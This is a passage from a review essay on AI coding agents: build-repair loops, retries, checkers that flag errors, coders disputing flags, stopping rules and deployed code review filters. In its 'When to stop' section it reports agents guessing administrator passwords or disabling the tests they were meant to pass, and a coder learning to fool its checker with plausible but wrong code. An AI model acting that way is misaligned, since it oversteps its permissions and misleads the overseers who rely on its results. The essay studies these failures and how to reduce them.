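| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.5% | 55.4% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 33.8% | 58.8% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 35.8% | 57.4% | 34.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.2% | 64.1% | 67.6% |

Repeated repair raised success by 8 to 27 points without a language model acting as a separate checker. This is the clearest evidence in these studies of what running the commands adds. But the agent in the first column got neither error messages nor further attempts, so the gain reflects both together. Testing an agent that could try again without seeing the errors would separate the two effects.

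Three runs of OSS-Build-Agent with GPT-4o come a little closer to isolating the effect of extra attempts. Each run had its own error messages, but no information passed between runs. The first run succeeded on 54.7% of projects, and at least one of the three succeeded on 65.5%. The two extra runs added about 11 points, but that gain depends on identifying the successful run. The experts' lists did this here, and a working pipeline would need a reliable checker to do it.

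The claim that success grows with the number of repairs is based on the same three runs. The run that averaged 4.8 repair attempts per project had 45.6% strict success, the run with 6.9 had 54.7%, and the run with 8.4 had 58.8%. But the agent decided when to stop, so a run in which it often gave up early would show both fewer attempts and fewer successes. The retrieval step also found different instructions in different runs. Three runs with no control over the number of attempts are weak evidence that a higher limit would help.

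The agent also has to interpret error messages correctly. In one project, the build ended with an error about a missing rule for installing the program. The cause was an earlier error about who owned the project's directory, which had stopped some of the project's code from downloading. An agent that worked on the last message would not have fixed the problem. In another project, the agent ran the build tool in the wrong folder and gave up, although the file it needed was in a subfolder called `src`.

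### Does discussion among agents help?

*CompileAgent* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can call a group discussion when a build fails. Three agents each analyse the error and propose commands, then revise their proposals after reading the others'. They stop when they agree or after three rounds. The system measures agreement by counting the terms their proposed commands share, so the agents can reach agreement by copying one another. The main agent can run the agreed commands in a container, which limits the damage if the group is wrong.

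Hu and colleagues tested the system on 100 popular projects with GPT-4o as the main agent. The system built 89% of them with the discussion tool and 71% without it. The main agent called the tool an average of 1.87 times per project, more than any other tool counted.

Build-Bench reached a different conclusion after running CompileAgent on its less popular projects. From a review of CompileAgent's actions, it reports that the main agent rarely started a discussion and tended to give up too easily, but it gives no count. It also mentions minor differences between CompileAgent's published code and the CompileAgent paper. Those differences and the change of projects could each explain part of the disagreement.

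On Build-Bench, CompileAgent achieved 50.7% strict success with GPT-4o. OSS-Build-Agent, which has no discussion tool, averaged 53.0% with the same model over three runs that differed by as much as 13 points, so the two systems are too close to rank. The 18-point gain in Hu and colleagues' own test is stronger evidence that the tool helps, but the gain may not come from the exchange of arguments. Removing the tool also removed a second model, DeepSeek-V2.5, which played the agents in the discussion, and the extra computation used on each error. A fair comparison would let DeepSeek propose a repair alone, with the same number of tokens.

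The discussion also differs from a rebuttal because all three agents accept that the build has failed and look for a repair rather than dispute the error report.

### Breaking out of repetitive repairs

Agents that repair builds often repeat similar fixes without making progress. Zhou and colleagues describe a case where Repo2Run encountered a version conflict, kept issuing similar installation commands, and then switched to a different installer. The switch changed the versions of other packages and caused new errors.

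In *DOCKSMITH*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) added a loop detector to a pipeline of four agents. One gathers information about the project, one writes instructions for building the container, one writes the test script, and one runs everything and diagnoses failures. The detector records which agents the system calls and what kind of failure follows. If the same combination of agents runs for several rounds without improving the result, the detector makes the system call other agents or change its strategy.

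The researchers then trained a model, DockSmith, on build attempts from this pipeline. On a benchmark of projects in nine languages, the original model made 3,757 errors (11.8 per attempt), while DockSmith made 2,161 (6.7 per attempt). Cases of switching back and forth between incompatible diagnoses fell by 60%. GPT-5.1 labelled the errors, so the exact counts are uncertain.

For example, one Ruby project needed three system packages, and the original model identified them one at a time, each after another failed build. It also twice went back to an earlier version of its build instructions, which brought back errors it had already fixed. It reached the 50-step limit after 37 errors. DockSmith installed all three packages at once and finished in 5 steps with 2 errors.

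The fall in errors measures the effect of training. The loop detector helped produce the training data, but Zhang, Ma and colleagues didn't test the pipeline without it. In a related test, dropping long and repetitive attempts from the training data raised the success rate only from 32.2% to 34.0%.

The system's approvals were also unreliable, even with fewer errors. DockSmith submitted a finished environment for 58.3% of tasks, but only 39.7% of tasks passed, so about a third of the environments it submitted were wrong.

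### What the checking agent adds

None of these studies compares its build system with and without the checking agent. Li and colleagues removed RepoLaunch's web search, its instructions for each language and its prepared images, one at a time, but kept the verifying agent and the retries in every test. Replacing the images with a bare operating system had the largest effect, lowering the build rate on the 152 tasks from 78.9% to 67.1%, although they write elsewhere in the paper that the images don't affect success.

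Comparisons with simpler systems don't provide the missing evidence. SWE-agent did worse than RepoLaunch, but it also lacked the web search. In *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (2026), the general-purpose Claude Code built more of 200 projects than three specialised systems. Dividing the work among dedicated agents is therefore not always an advantage.

*app.build* (Kniazev, Kravchenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that generates small web applications in isolated containers and sends each part back for repair if it fails a check. The checks are programs, not agents. Kniazev and colleagues removed them one at a time, and people then judged whether each of 30 applications started and matched the request.

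| Checks in use | Usable applications | Average quality, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 73.3% | 8.06 |
| Without tests of the server code | 80.0% | 7.78 |
| Without style and error rules | 80.0% | 8.25 |
| Without automated browser tests | 90.0% | 8.62 |

Fewer applications were usable with the browser tests than without them. Kniazev and colleagues found that these tests were brittle and rejected working applications. The coder then presumably wasted its attempts on false alarms or broke something. The server code tests were worth keeping, because without them the share of applications in which users could view and edit their data properly fell from 90% to 60%.

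The browser tests made a difference of only five applications. Even in the most favourable case, where exactly five applications changed and all improved, chance would produce a result this one-sided about one time in sixteen. Still, the experiment shows why a team should measure each check separately.

### Disputing a failed build

SetupX comes closest to having agents dispute whether a build works. After the setup agent finishes, a "Prosecutor" agent inspects the container. It imports the main dependencies, tries commands from the documentation, runs the tests and files charges for suspected problems. It is instructed, "when in doubt, prosecute". A "Judge" agent then runs one or two commands to check each charge. It dismisses the charge if the result contradicts it, if the missing package is optional, or if the cause lies outside the setup. The build passes if no charges remain.

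This fits the evidence on disputes well, because the Judge has to gather new evidence instead of weighing two arguments. But the Judge can only remove charges, so a fault the Prosecutor misses goes undetected. In the main comparison, the same model served as the setup agent, the Prosecutor and the Judge, so it could make the same mistake in all three roles.

By this standard, SetupX built 92% of 100 Python projects and Claude Code built 73%. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many charges the Judge dismissed or how often its rulings were right, so these results don't show what the second agent contributed. The setup agent takes no part in the hearing.

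No study described here compares build success with and without a coder's right to dispute an error report. The closest evidence is a program-writing experiment in Sion and April (2026), *Who Verifies the Builder?*. A coder wrote three small web services from specifications, and a checker in a fresh session wrote tests for them. When a test failed, the coder received the input, the observed behaviour and the requirement that the program had supposedly broken, but not the test itself. The coder could reject the report if it contradicted the specification. The exchange lasted up to three rounds, and the researchers ran each service five times.

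In one run, the coder rejected an error report and exposed a fault in the test runner that the researchers had missed. The runner called every test without arguments, so any test that needed them crashed, whatever program it was testing. This accounted for 282 of the 323 tests that had failed on a correct reference program. The coder correctly replied that the errors came from the way the tests were called, and left its program alone. A coder required to act on every report would have looked for a nonexistent fault in its program.

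The experiment can't show how often such a right does harm. The coder's final programs were correct in all 15 runs under every condition, so it never had a faulty program to defend, and the researchers didn't test a version in which it had to comply. The fresh checker did write better tests than the coder. Sion and April planted 46 faults in reference versions of the services, and the checker's tests caught 95% of them on average, compared with 85% for the coder's own tests.

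The release rule also blocked programs when the coder was right, because it counted every failed test against a program, including tests the coder had disputed. With the most thorough checker, it blocked a correct program in 14 of the 15 runs. Fixing the test runner would have reduced that to 8, and leaving out all invalid tests would have reduced it to 2. Sion and April recommend that the release report list which tests the coder disputes and why, so that a person can rule on them.

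## What retries add, and what a successful run leaves unproved

When a checker rejects a program, the coder usually sees an error message and tries again. Build-Bench found that repeated repair helped, but it could not separate the effect of the error message from that of another attempt. An experiment with official European statistics separates the two and measures how often a program runs without an error but gives a wrong answer. Compilers are the simplest case to start with because they check so little.

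### What a compiler catches

In *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi (2026) gave 16 language models 699 tasks to solve in C. Each model first wrote one program per task without a compiler. In the second condition, a model whose program failed to compile received the program and the compiler's message, and could try again until a program compiled or it had made five attempts in all.

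The share of programs that compiled rose for every model, by 5 to 79 percentage points. On the tasks that improved most, the number of erroneous solutions fell from 948 to 334, and the researchers sorted the remaining errors by type.

| Type of error | Reduction |
|---|---|
| Call to a function that doesn't exist, or no main function | 86.8% |
| Faulty syntax | 75.5% |
| No code in the answer | 66.5% |
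| Code in another language, usually Python | 43.6% |
| Code mixed with text, so that the system couldn't extract it | 35.7% |

References to missing header files also became less common. Errors that the compiler describes precisely, such as a missing function that it names, fell the most. When a model submits Python to a C compiler, it gets a list of syntax errors that don't identify the real problem, which is that the code is in the wrong language.

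The 65% drop overstates the improvement because it covers only the tasks that improved most. Averaged over all 16 models and all 699 tasks, the share of programs that failed to compile fell from about 47% to 27%, a reduction of 42%. The models without a compiler had only one attempt, so some of the gain may come from retrying.

Compiling is weak evidence that a program does its job. Kjellberg and colleagues checked the programs for three tasks by hand, 48 in each condition. With the compiler, the number of incorrect programs fell from 26 to 14, but fully correct ones rose only from 12 to 16. Most of the improvement was an increase in programs that attempted the task but lacked something essential. Three tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but a loop that stops when the code compiles isn't designed to fix anything else.

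### Programs that run and give the wrong answer

Necula (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, used a stricter check. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote programs to answer 30 questions from the data of Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, such as the gap between female and male unemployment. An answer counted as correct only if the program ran and the dataset, filters, shape, values and unit were all right. A program that ran and produced well-formed output but failed any of the other tests was a *silent error*. For example, using the total population where the question calls for the labour force gives a plausible number and no warning.

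The experiment had four conditions. In A, the coder received the question, the name of the dataset and the required output format. B added a card listing the dataset's codes and units. C used the same card and allowed up to three attempts, with diagnostics after each failure. The diagnostics covered forbidden code, crashes and malformed output, but not whether the answer was right. D also allowed three attempts, but after a failure the system sent the original request again, without the failed program or any notice of the failure. Necula ran every question three times, which gives 90 runs per condition.

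| Condition | Programs that ran | Correct answers | Silent errors among programs that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: question only | 71 | 25 (28%) | 65% |
| B: with the card | 69 | 46 (51%) | 33% |
| C: card, retries with diagnostics | 90 | 69 (77%) | 23% |
| D: card, retries without diagnostics | 87 | 69 (77%) | 21% |

The diagnostics added no measurable benefit. In C, the coder tried to repair 20 failed runs and got 14 right (70%). In D, fresh attempts at 15 failed runs got 10 right (67%). The samples are small, and the margin of error on the difference between C and D is about ±13 percentage points. Diagnostics that described the meaning of the data might have helped more.

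Retries account for only part of the 26-point gain over B, though Necula credits them with all of it. The coder saw the same prompt for its first attempt in B, C and D, so those attempts should have been about equally good, but 46 were right in B, 55 in C and 59 in D. Retries supplied only 14 of the 23 extra correct answers in C (16 percentage points) and 10 of the 23 in D (11 points). The rest came from better first attempts, which could be luck.

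Retries can't explain the fall in silent errors from 33% to 21%, because the system retried only when a program failed to run or broke the format. Retries did produce more running programs, but in D, 77% of these were correct, compared with 80% of the programs that ran on the first attempt. The card made the clearest difference, cutting the number of answers with wrong filters from 39 to 4.

An earlier run of the same experiment shows how an incomplete specification creates false alarms. The scoring program required a particular key in each ranking and a particular unit format, but the prompt mentioned neither. Condition C scored 53% under those rules and 77% once the prompt stated them. When Necula rescored the old answers and accepted any key, the score rose to 74%, so 19 of the 42 apparent errors were correct answers in a different format. More attempts would not reliably have helped,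 because the coder had not been told the required format.

### The arithmetic of retrying

A short calculation explains why retries raise the number of accepted programs without making them more reliable. It uses three quantities:

- *p* is the chance that an attempt is correct.
- *s* is the chance that the checker accepts a correct program.
- *a* is the chance that the checker accepts a wrong program.

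An attempt can pass by being correct and accepted, which has probability *ps*, or by being wrong and accepted, which has probability (1 − *p*)*a*. The chance that it passes is therefore

*q* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*a*

If the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *q*)^*k*, so the system accepts a program within *k* attempts with probability

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

Among accepted programs, the share that are correct is *ps*/*q*. This share doesn't depend on the number of attempts, because a program that passes on the fifth attempt went through the same check as one that passes on the first. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the same result for a system that picks at random among the accepted candidates. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) notes that unlimited attempts raise the system's accuracy only to the share of accepted answers that are correct.

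In the following invented example, the coder has three attempts and 40% of attempts are correct. A rebuttal raises *s* when it gets false alarms withdrawn and raises *a* when it gets genuine flags withdrawn.

| | *s* | *a* | Tasks with an accepted program | Correct share of accepted programs | Correct programs per 100 tasks | Wrong programs per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rebuttal | 0.7 | 0.1 | 71% | 82% | 58.7 | 12.6 |
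| Rebuttal that also excuses wrong code | 0.9 | 0.2 | 86% | 75% | 64.5 | 21.5 |
| Rebuttal that removes only false alarms | 0.9 | 0.1 | 80% | 86% | 69.0 | 11.5 |

The careless rebuttal has the highest acceptance rate, the figure a team sees most easily. Compared with the system without a rebuttal, it delivers about 6 more correct programs and about 9 more wrong ones per 100 tasks.

The ratio of correct to wrong programs among those accepted is

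[*p*/(1 − *p*)] × (*s*/*a*)

A rebuttal therefore makes accepted code more reliable only if it raises *s* by a larger factor than it raises *a*. In the example, *s* rises from 0.7 to 0.9, so *a* could rise from 0.1 to about 0.129 before the accepted code became less reliable.

Iyengar applies this condition to another way of reconsidering a verdict, replacing a single verdict with the majority of nine, each from a language-model judge picked at random from a pool of eight. On a set of mathematics problems, this multiplied the acceptance rate of wrong answers by 1.05 and that of correct answers by 1.03, and accuracy hardly changed. On a set of science questions, the factors were 0.75 and 1.07, and accuracy rose by 1 to 5 points, depending on the number of candidate answers.

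A checker that can only reject programs also needs retries to raise the number of correct results. With one attempt, the example system delivers 28 correct programs per 100 tasks, compared with 40 without a checker. With a second attempt, it delivers 46. Iyengar found the same effect in data from SWE-bench Verified. With a single attempt, filtering patches through a language-model checker lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the checker rejected correct patches and the system had no other patches to submit. The filter also kept out some wrong patches, which may be worth the loss where a wrong patch would do serious harm.

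A team also has to measure *a* again after changing the coder. When Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval, the benchmark's basic tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Stronger models make subtler mistakes, so a smaller share of their wrong programs fails a simple test. They also write fewer wrong programs, which tends to reduce the number accepted.

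### When one attempt depends on another

The formula holds only if every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. Tasks differ in difficulty, so this is rarely true. According to Iyengar, Llama 3 8B solves an average problem in one mathematics collection 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them at least once. Using the solve rates Iyengar measured for each problem, the figure is only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

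When tasks differ in difficulty, accepted code also becomes less reliable as attempts increase. Suppose the coder in the example above succeeds 80% of the time on half of the tasks and never on the other half. Its average success rate is still 40%, and *s* and *a* are still 0.7 and 0.1. After one attempt, 82% of accepted programs are correct, as before. After three attempts the share is 75%, and after ten it is 58%. The system finishes most of the easy tasks early, so later attempts mainly give the checker more chances to accept a wrong solution to a task the coder can't solve.

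In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) let models keep trying HumanEval problems until a program passed the benchmark's basic tests, then ran a much larger set of tests to find which of those programs were wrong. The proportion of wrong programs rose with the number of attempts, steeply for some models and gradually for others.

False alarms can also repeat. If *s* is 0.7, the checker might reject a random 30% of correct programs, or it might misread the specification on 30% of tasks and reject every correct program for them. Retries get around random rejections, since another correct attempt will probably pass. When the checker has misread the specification, retries make the result worse, because only a wrong program can pass, and with enough attempts one probably will. A rebuttal or an independent test could correct the misreading.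 Repeated false alarms are therefore the strongest reason to let a coder dispute a flag instead of just trying again.

Attempts also depend on each other when the coder sees its own failed program. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) compared four ways of retrying short Python exercises, allowing up to eight retries. The table gives the share of tasks that each of three sizes of the model Qwen2.5-Coder solved.

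| What the model saw after a failure | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original task only | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Its program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Its program and the failed test | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with a request to diagnose the fault first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

The smaller models did better on retries when they saw only the task and not their failed program. Verma attributes this to *anchoring*. Models that saw their failed program produced a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when they saw only the task. Eight retries that mostly repeat the same program provide far fewer than eight independent attempts. The disadvantage of seeing the failed program shrank as the models improved, and a second model family showed the same trend.

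Stronger models may do better by repairing their code than by starting afresh. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, gave four models five attempts at each HumanEval problem, either repairing their own code from error messages or starting afresh. Llama 3.1 8B solved 76.8% of the problems by repair and 79.9% with fresh attempts. The figures were 93.3% and 90.9% for Llama 3.3 70B, and 89.6% and 86.0% for Llama 4 Scout. Qwen3 32B solved 92.7% either way. This is modest evidence for repair, because its leads with Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout amount to only four and six problems, and the fresh attempts used a more random setting. Repair used fewer tokens with every model.

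In Arimbur's wider test of seven models, success depended on what the error message showed. The models repaired about 77% of programs that used an undefined name and 66% of those with faulty syntax, but only 45% of those that ran and gave a wrong result. This order matches the compiler experiment and suggests that diagnostics help more with mistakes that a compiler or interpreter can identify than with mistakes about what the program should do.

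Feedback can help even when it isn't about the failure. In *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (Aphale and Singh, 2026), a model wrote programs to control a simulated robot arm. After a failure, it received a short instruction chosen for that failure, such as a reminder to grasp the object before lifting it, and wrote a new program. Within five retries it recovered from 85.3% of 252 failures, compared with 68.3% without instructions. But instructions chosen for a different failure on the same task worked just as well (86.1%), and so did a fixed set of instructions for each task. The model seems to have needed general advice about the task, much as the coder in the Eurostat experiment needed the card.

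Wrong advice made the model recover from fewer failures. One task required the arm to hold a nut by its rim, but the instructions said to grasp objects at the centre. The model recovered from 82.5% of failures with this advice and 97.5% without it. A false alarm that includes repair instructions could mislead a coder in the same way.

### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of attempts. In Arimbur's experiments, two rounds of repair gave 76% to 95% of the gain from four. In the compiler experiment, all but the two smallest models had reached at least 92% of their final number of compiling programs by the third attempt. But Verma's models had eight retries, and the first two gave only about half of the total gain.

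None of these figures accounts for wrong programs that pass. In the invented example where half of the tasks are impossible, the third attempt adds 4.9 correct programs and 4.2 wrong ones per 100 tasks. The fourth adds 2.1 correct and 3.7 wrong. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the system should stop after three attempts. Stroebl and colleagues made this comparison with real programs from four models that are now old. When they set the harm of a wrong program at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for every model. When they set the harm high enough, the best number of attempts was zero.

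In *LLM-Enhanced Symbolic Control for Safety-Critical Applications*, Bayat, Abate and colleagues (2025) limited the loop to two rounds for a different reason. Their coder turned written descriptions of obstacles and destinations into code for a program that plans safe movements, and a checker compared the code with the description. In longer loops, the coder sometimes learned to get past the checker with code that looked valid but was wrong. In the formula, *a* rises from one round to the next because the coder also learns from each rejection what the checker looks for.

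After the second failure, the system stops and passes the checker's last report to the user. From 60 descriptions, it produced 39 correct programs with the checker and 34 without it, and the checker blocked most of the incorrect ones. Bayat and colleagues don't say how often the coder deceived the checker or compare different limits, so two rounds is a cautious choice that hasn't been shown to be the best. A trusted test hidden from the coder would protect against deception more directly, because the coder couldn't tailor its code to it.

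A fixed limit can also stop a coder that is making progress. FlakiDock, a system that Shabani, Alian and colleagues (2024) describe in *Dockerfile Flakiness*, repairs the instruction files for containers whose builds have stopped working because something outside the file changed. It gives up when the same kind of error has occurred three times, rather than after a fixed number of attempts, so it can work through a series of different errors, as a build often requires. The researchers chose this rule after noticing that the model, GPT-4, kept proposing bad repairs once it had failed three times with the same error. FlakiDock repaired 73.5% of 344 files with its feedback loop and 63.1% without it, but the researchers didn't test the stopping rule separately.

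A repeated build error nearly always means the fault is still there, but a checker that only reads the code may be repeating a false alarm. When such a checker raises the same flag after a repair, testing the flag would be better than asking for another repair.

Agents seldom stop on their own when they should. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took repair tasks that agents could solve and added obstacles, such as a source folder the agent had no permission to change. Each agent had 80 steps. For each obstacle, the researchers defined in advance what an agent had to observe before it could know it needed outside help.

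In 98.6% of runs with an obstacle that only a person could remove, the agents had seen enough to know they were stuck, on average by about step 7.5. They then made another 39 tool calls on average, and 34.0% of runs used up all 80 steps. Some agents guessed administrator passwords or disabled the tests they were supposed to pass, always after they had seen this evidence.

Giving the agents a tool for requesting human help, with instructions on when to use it, reduced the share of runs that used up every step from 34.0% to 6.7%. The share of runs with unsafe actions after that point fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. The agents could already end a run by reporting that they hadn't verified their work, so the improvement came from a clearer way to hand over the task. The effect varied by model. Kimi K2.5, which had often run to the limit, improved greatly, while Qwen3-Coder 30B asked for help in only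 a fifth of the runs that needed it.

The tool also led some agents to give up too early. In ten runs, an agent asked for help with a fault that would have cleared after two failed calls, and submitted no repair. Nearly all the requests described the obstacle and the help needed, but 36% left out part of what the agent had already changed or tested, so the next person would have to work that out again.

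One condition in this benchmark resembles a false alarm, because the bug the agent was asked to fix was already gone. The tool made no significant difference there. The agent should have checked the code and reported that the bug was absent, which asking for help does not accomplish. Nor would a limit on attempts, which would record the task as a failure even though the code was sound. A coder in this position needs to be able to reject the error report and attach the result of a run as evidence.

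## False alarms in deployed code review tools

Most deployed review tools post the checker's flags as comments on a pull request, where a developer has to check each one against the code and decide what to do. A developer who has chased several false alarms may stop reading the comments and miss the genuine flags. Companies therefore filter flags before posting them. Like a disputing agent, the filter can reject a flag, but no one argues for the flags it rejects, and developers never see them.

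### The price of posting a flag

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of Codex, its coding agent. They accept somewhat lower recall in exchange for fewer false alarms, and they justify the trade with a cost formula. In shorter notation, a flag is worth posting if

*pS* − *V* − (1 − *p*)*F* > 0

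Here *p* is the chance that the flag is genuine, *S* is what a genuine flag saves, *V* is the cost of having a person check it, and *F* is the further damage that a false alarm does. Rearranging gives the lowest chance at which posting pays:

*p* > (*V* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*)

The numbers in this example are invented because OpenAI doesn't publish its own. A correct flag saves 60 minutes of later debugging, checking any flag takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 30, perhaps on a needless edit. Posting a flag then saves time on average if its chance of being right is above 40/90, or about 44%. A flag with an 80% chance of being right saves 32 minutes on average, and one with a 30% chance loses 13.

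The threshold depends heavily on how much time a correct flag would save. If the fault would take ten hours to clean up, a flag with a 6% chance of being correct is worth posting. If a correct flag would save only five minutes, it is never worth posting, because checking it takes longer. Trębacz and colleagues make the same point about correct but trivial comments, such as one reporting a typo in a personal research notebook.

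In the first section's worked example, the checker raised 18 genuine flags and 24 false alarms. If each genuine flag saves 50 minutes and each false alarm wastes 40, posting all 42 would lose an hour in total. After the second agent disputed the flags, 16.2 genuine flags and 6 false alarms remained, and posting those would save nine and a half hours. A filter therefore saves time overall if it removes more than 1.25 false alarms for every genuine flag it removes.

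The formula treats each flag separately, so it probably understates the harm of frequent false alarms. The tenth false alarm in a week may do more damage than the first, because by then the developer may ignore a genuine flag that follows. The formula also needs an estimate of *p*, and the checker's own confidence may be an unreliable guide because it can be high even for a fault the checker invented.

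### OpenAI's reviewer and its stricter counterpart in training

OpenAI's main remedy for false alarms is to give the checker access to the whole repository and let it run code. Trębacz and colleagues first had GPT-5 review changes from the diff alone, which lists the lines a change adds and removes. Human evaluators found that, on recent changes to popular open-source projects, it made many high-impact comments but also raised many false alarms. With repository access and code execution, the same model caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training a model specifically for review improved the results again. The researchers added repository access and code execution together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

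In a test on known faults in OpenAI's own code, the reviewer caught a large share of the serious ones with a small fraction of the tokens the coder used. More computation mainly made its confidence more accurate and reduced false alarms. But the test contained only faults that people had already confirmed, so it couldn't show whether the reviewer's new findings were right.

When the review tool comments on a pull request, the author changes the code in 52.7% of cases. The rate is 46% for pull requests written entirely by Codex and 53% for those written by humans. The same underlying model writes and reviews the Codex changes. The lower rate could mean that the tool raises more false alarms on Codex's code, or only that people who delegate a task to Codex care less about small faults. By October 2025, the tool was reviewing more than 100,000 external pull requests a day, and over 80% of the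 reactions to its comments were positive.

OpenAI also uses automatic checkers while training models to write code, and it lets them be much more sensitive. This fits the formula, because no person reads the flags in training, so *V* is close to zero, and a false alarm only gives one of a great many attempts a wrong score. If *V* were zero and *F* were 5 minutes' worth of harm, a flag would be worth raising at an 8% chance of being right. A training checker can also have extra information about the task, which lets it enforce the instructions precisely, while a deployed reviewer often has to guess what the developer intended from incomplete specifications and changing conventions.

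False alarms in training still do some harm. A coder that learns to satisfy an over-sensitive checker may start to write overcautious or stylised code that frustrates users. Trębacz and colleagues therefore treat the deployed reviewer as a separate training task. A sensitive training checker will probably raise too many flags if a team reuses it to review its developers' work.

### Anthropic's verification step

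Anthropic's code review service verifies suspected bugs before posting them. According to *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, Anthropic's announcement of the service, several agents search a pull request for bugs in parallel, verify what they find to remove false alarms, and rank the remaining bugs by severity. The product's documentation, *Code Review*, adds that the verification step checks each candidate "against actual code behavior". A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average, depending partly on how many candidates need verifying.

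Anthropic ran the system on nearly all its own pull requests before launch. The share that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. The reviewer reported findings in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, averaging 7.5, and in 31% of those with fewer than 50. Engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect. Anthropic doesn't report how many candidate findings the verification step removed, or how many of those were real bugs, so the figures don't show what the step contributes.

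The documentation, which mentions a change made in July 2026, still describes the service as a research preview for business customers. Teams can set a stricter standard for reported findings in two ways. A `REVIEW.md` file can require evidence, such as a file and line number for any claim about behaviour, before the reviewer posts a certain kind of finding. This resembles the revised Adversarial Review's requirement to cite code. A separate command for reviewing changes on a developer's own computer has effort levels, and the lower ones report only the highest-confidence findings.

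The reviewer doesn't respond when a developer replies to one of its comments, and the reply doesn't change the finding. Developers can rate a finding with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which Anthropic later uses to tune the system. Being unable to dispute a finding matters less here than it would in a loop between agents, because findings never block a change and developers can ignore false alarms. They lose the chance to ignore a false alarm if a coding agent acts on the findings automatically, as it can with the local command's `--fix` option.

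### When a comment depends on code outside the change

A filter that receives only the diff needs a way to handle claims about the rest of the program. For example, a checker might report that a changed function now returns nothing for an empty order and that the billing module will crash as a result. The diff shows the function's new behavior but nothing about the billing module. Two recent filters would treat this comment in opposite ways.

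*OpenCodeReview* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, which Alibaba has released as open source, that assigns one agent to each changed file. The agent can read other files and search the repository, for up to 30 steps by default. A second call to the same model then filters the agent's comments. This filter sees only the diff and the comments, and it removes a comment only if the diff directly contradicts it. Comments that rely on code outside the diff stay, because the first agent may have seen the evidence. The filter can't add comments, and if its answer is unreadable, the system keeps every comment.

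The researchers tested the system on AACR-Bench, which has 200 real pull requests and 1,505 expert-verified review comments. In this test, a tool's comment counts as genuine only if it matches one of those 1,505. The table shows three of the six models they tried.

| Model | Tool | Comments | Matches | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenCodeReview | 889 | 301 | 33.9% | 20.0% |
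| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 5,980 | 435 | 7.2% | 28.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | OpenCodeReview | 465 | 176 | 37.8% | 11.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 1,200 | 191 | 15.9% | 12.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenCodeReview | 728 | 234 | 32.1% | 15.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 266 | 74 | 27.8% | 4.9% |

OpenCodeReview's precision was between 25% and 38% across all six models, while Claude Code's was between 7% and 16% across the five models tested with it. With Opus 4.6, Claude Code found 134 more of the expert comments than OpenCodeReview but made over 5,000 more comments in total. The difference in precision between OpenCodeReview and Codex is small enough that it could be due to chance, though Codex found far fewer of the expert comments.

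Li and colleagues credit the filter for the high precision, but they never ran the system without it. OpenCodeReview also selects files by fixed rules, gives each agent a checklist for its type of file, and limits the agent to six tools. Any of these could reduce the number of weak comments. The results come from a benchmark, so they don't show how developers respond to the tool.

HalluJudge, a filter for the review comments that the software company Atlassian generates, would probably reject the comment about the billing module. *HalluJudge* (Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a hallucinated comment as one that makes at least one claim the diff doesn't fully support. A model reads the diff and the comment and scores the mismatch from 0 to 4. It gives the score directly in the simplest version, but in the most elaborate it first argues that the comment fits the diff, then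 that it doesn't, then traces each claim to particular lines and considers what lies outside the diff.

The test used 143 comments generated on 97 pull requests from Atlassian's internal projects. Two people independently labelled each comment as hallucinated or not, and a third settled their disagreements, which left 32 comments (22%) labelled as hallucinated. With Gemini 3, the elaborate version reached an F1 of 0.85 at about 1.4 cents per comment, and the simple version reached 0.82 at 0.9 cents. Atlassian's reviewer writes more than 40,000 comments a month, so the simple version would cost about $360 a month.

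HalluJudge was much worse at predicting which comments developers liked. Of 557 comments that Atlassian's developers had rated, 370 (66%) had a thumbs-up. Among the comments that HalluJudge passed, 67% to 72% had one, depending on the version. The simple version with Gemini 3 passed only 65% of the comments with a thumbs-up. From these figures, it would have hidden about 130 comments that developers liked and 79 that they disliked. If the ratings are a guide to which flags are genuine, that filter would do more harm than good under the invented costs above.

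However, ratings are a poor guide to whether the diff supports a comment. A comment can be accurate but trivial, and a developer may like one that correctly describes a problem in another file. Probably HalluJudge does detect claims that the diff doesn't support, but many of those claims are useful anyway. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues propose it as a safeguard for Atlassian's reviewer but report no trial in which it filtered live comments. A team using HalluJudge could send the comments it rejects to an agent with repository access instead of deleting them.

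### How developers answer Copilot, Cursor and Codex

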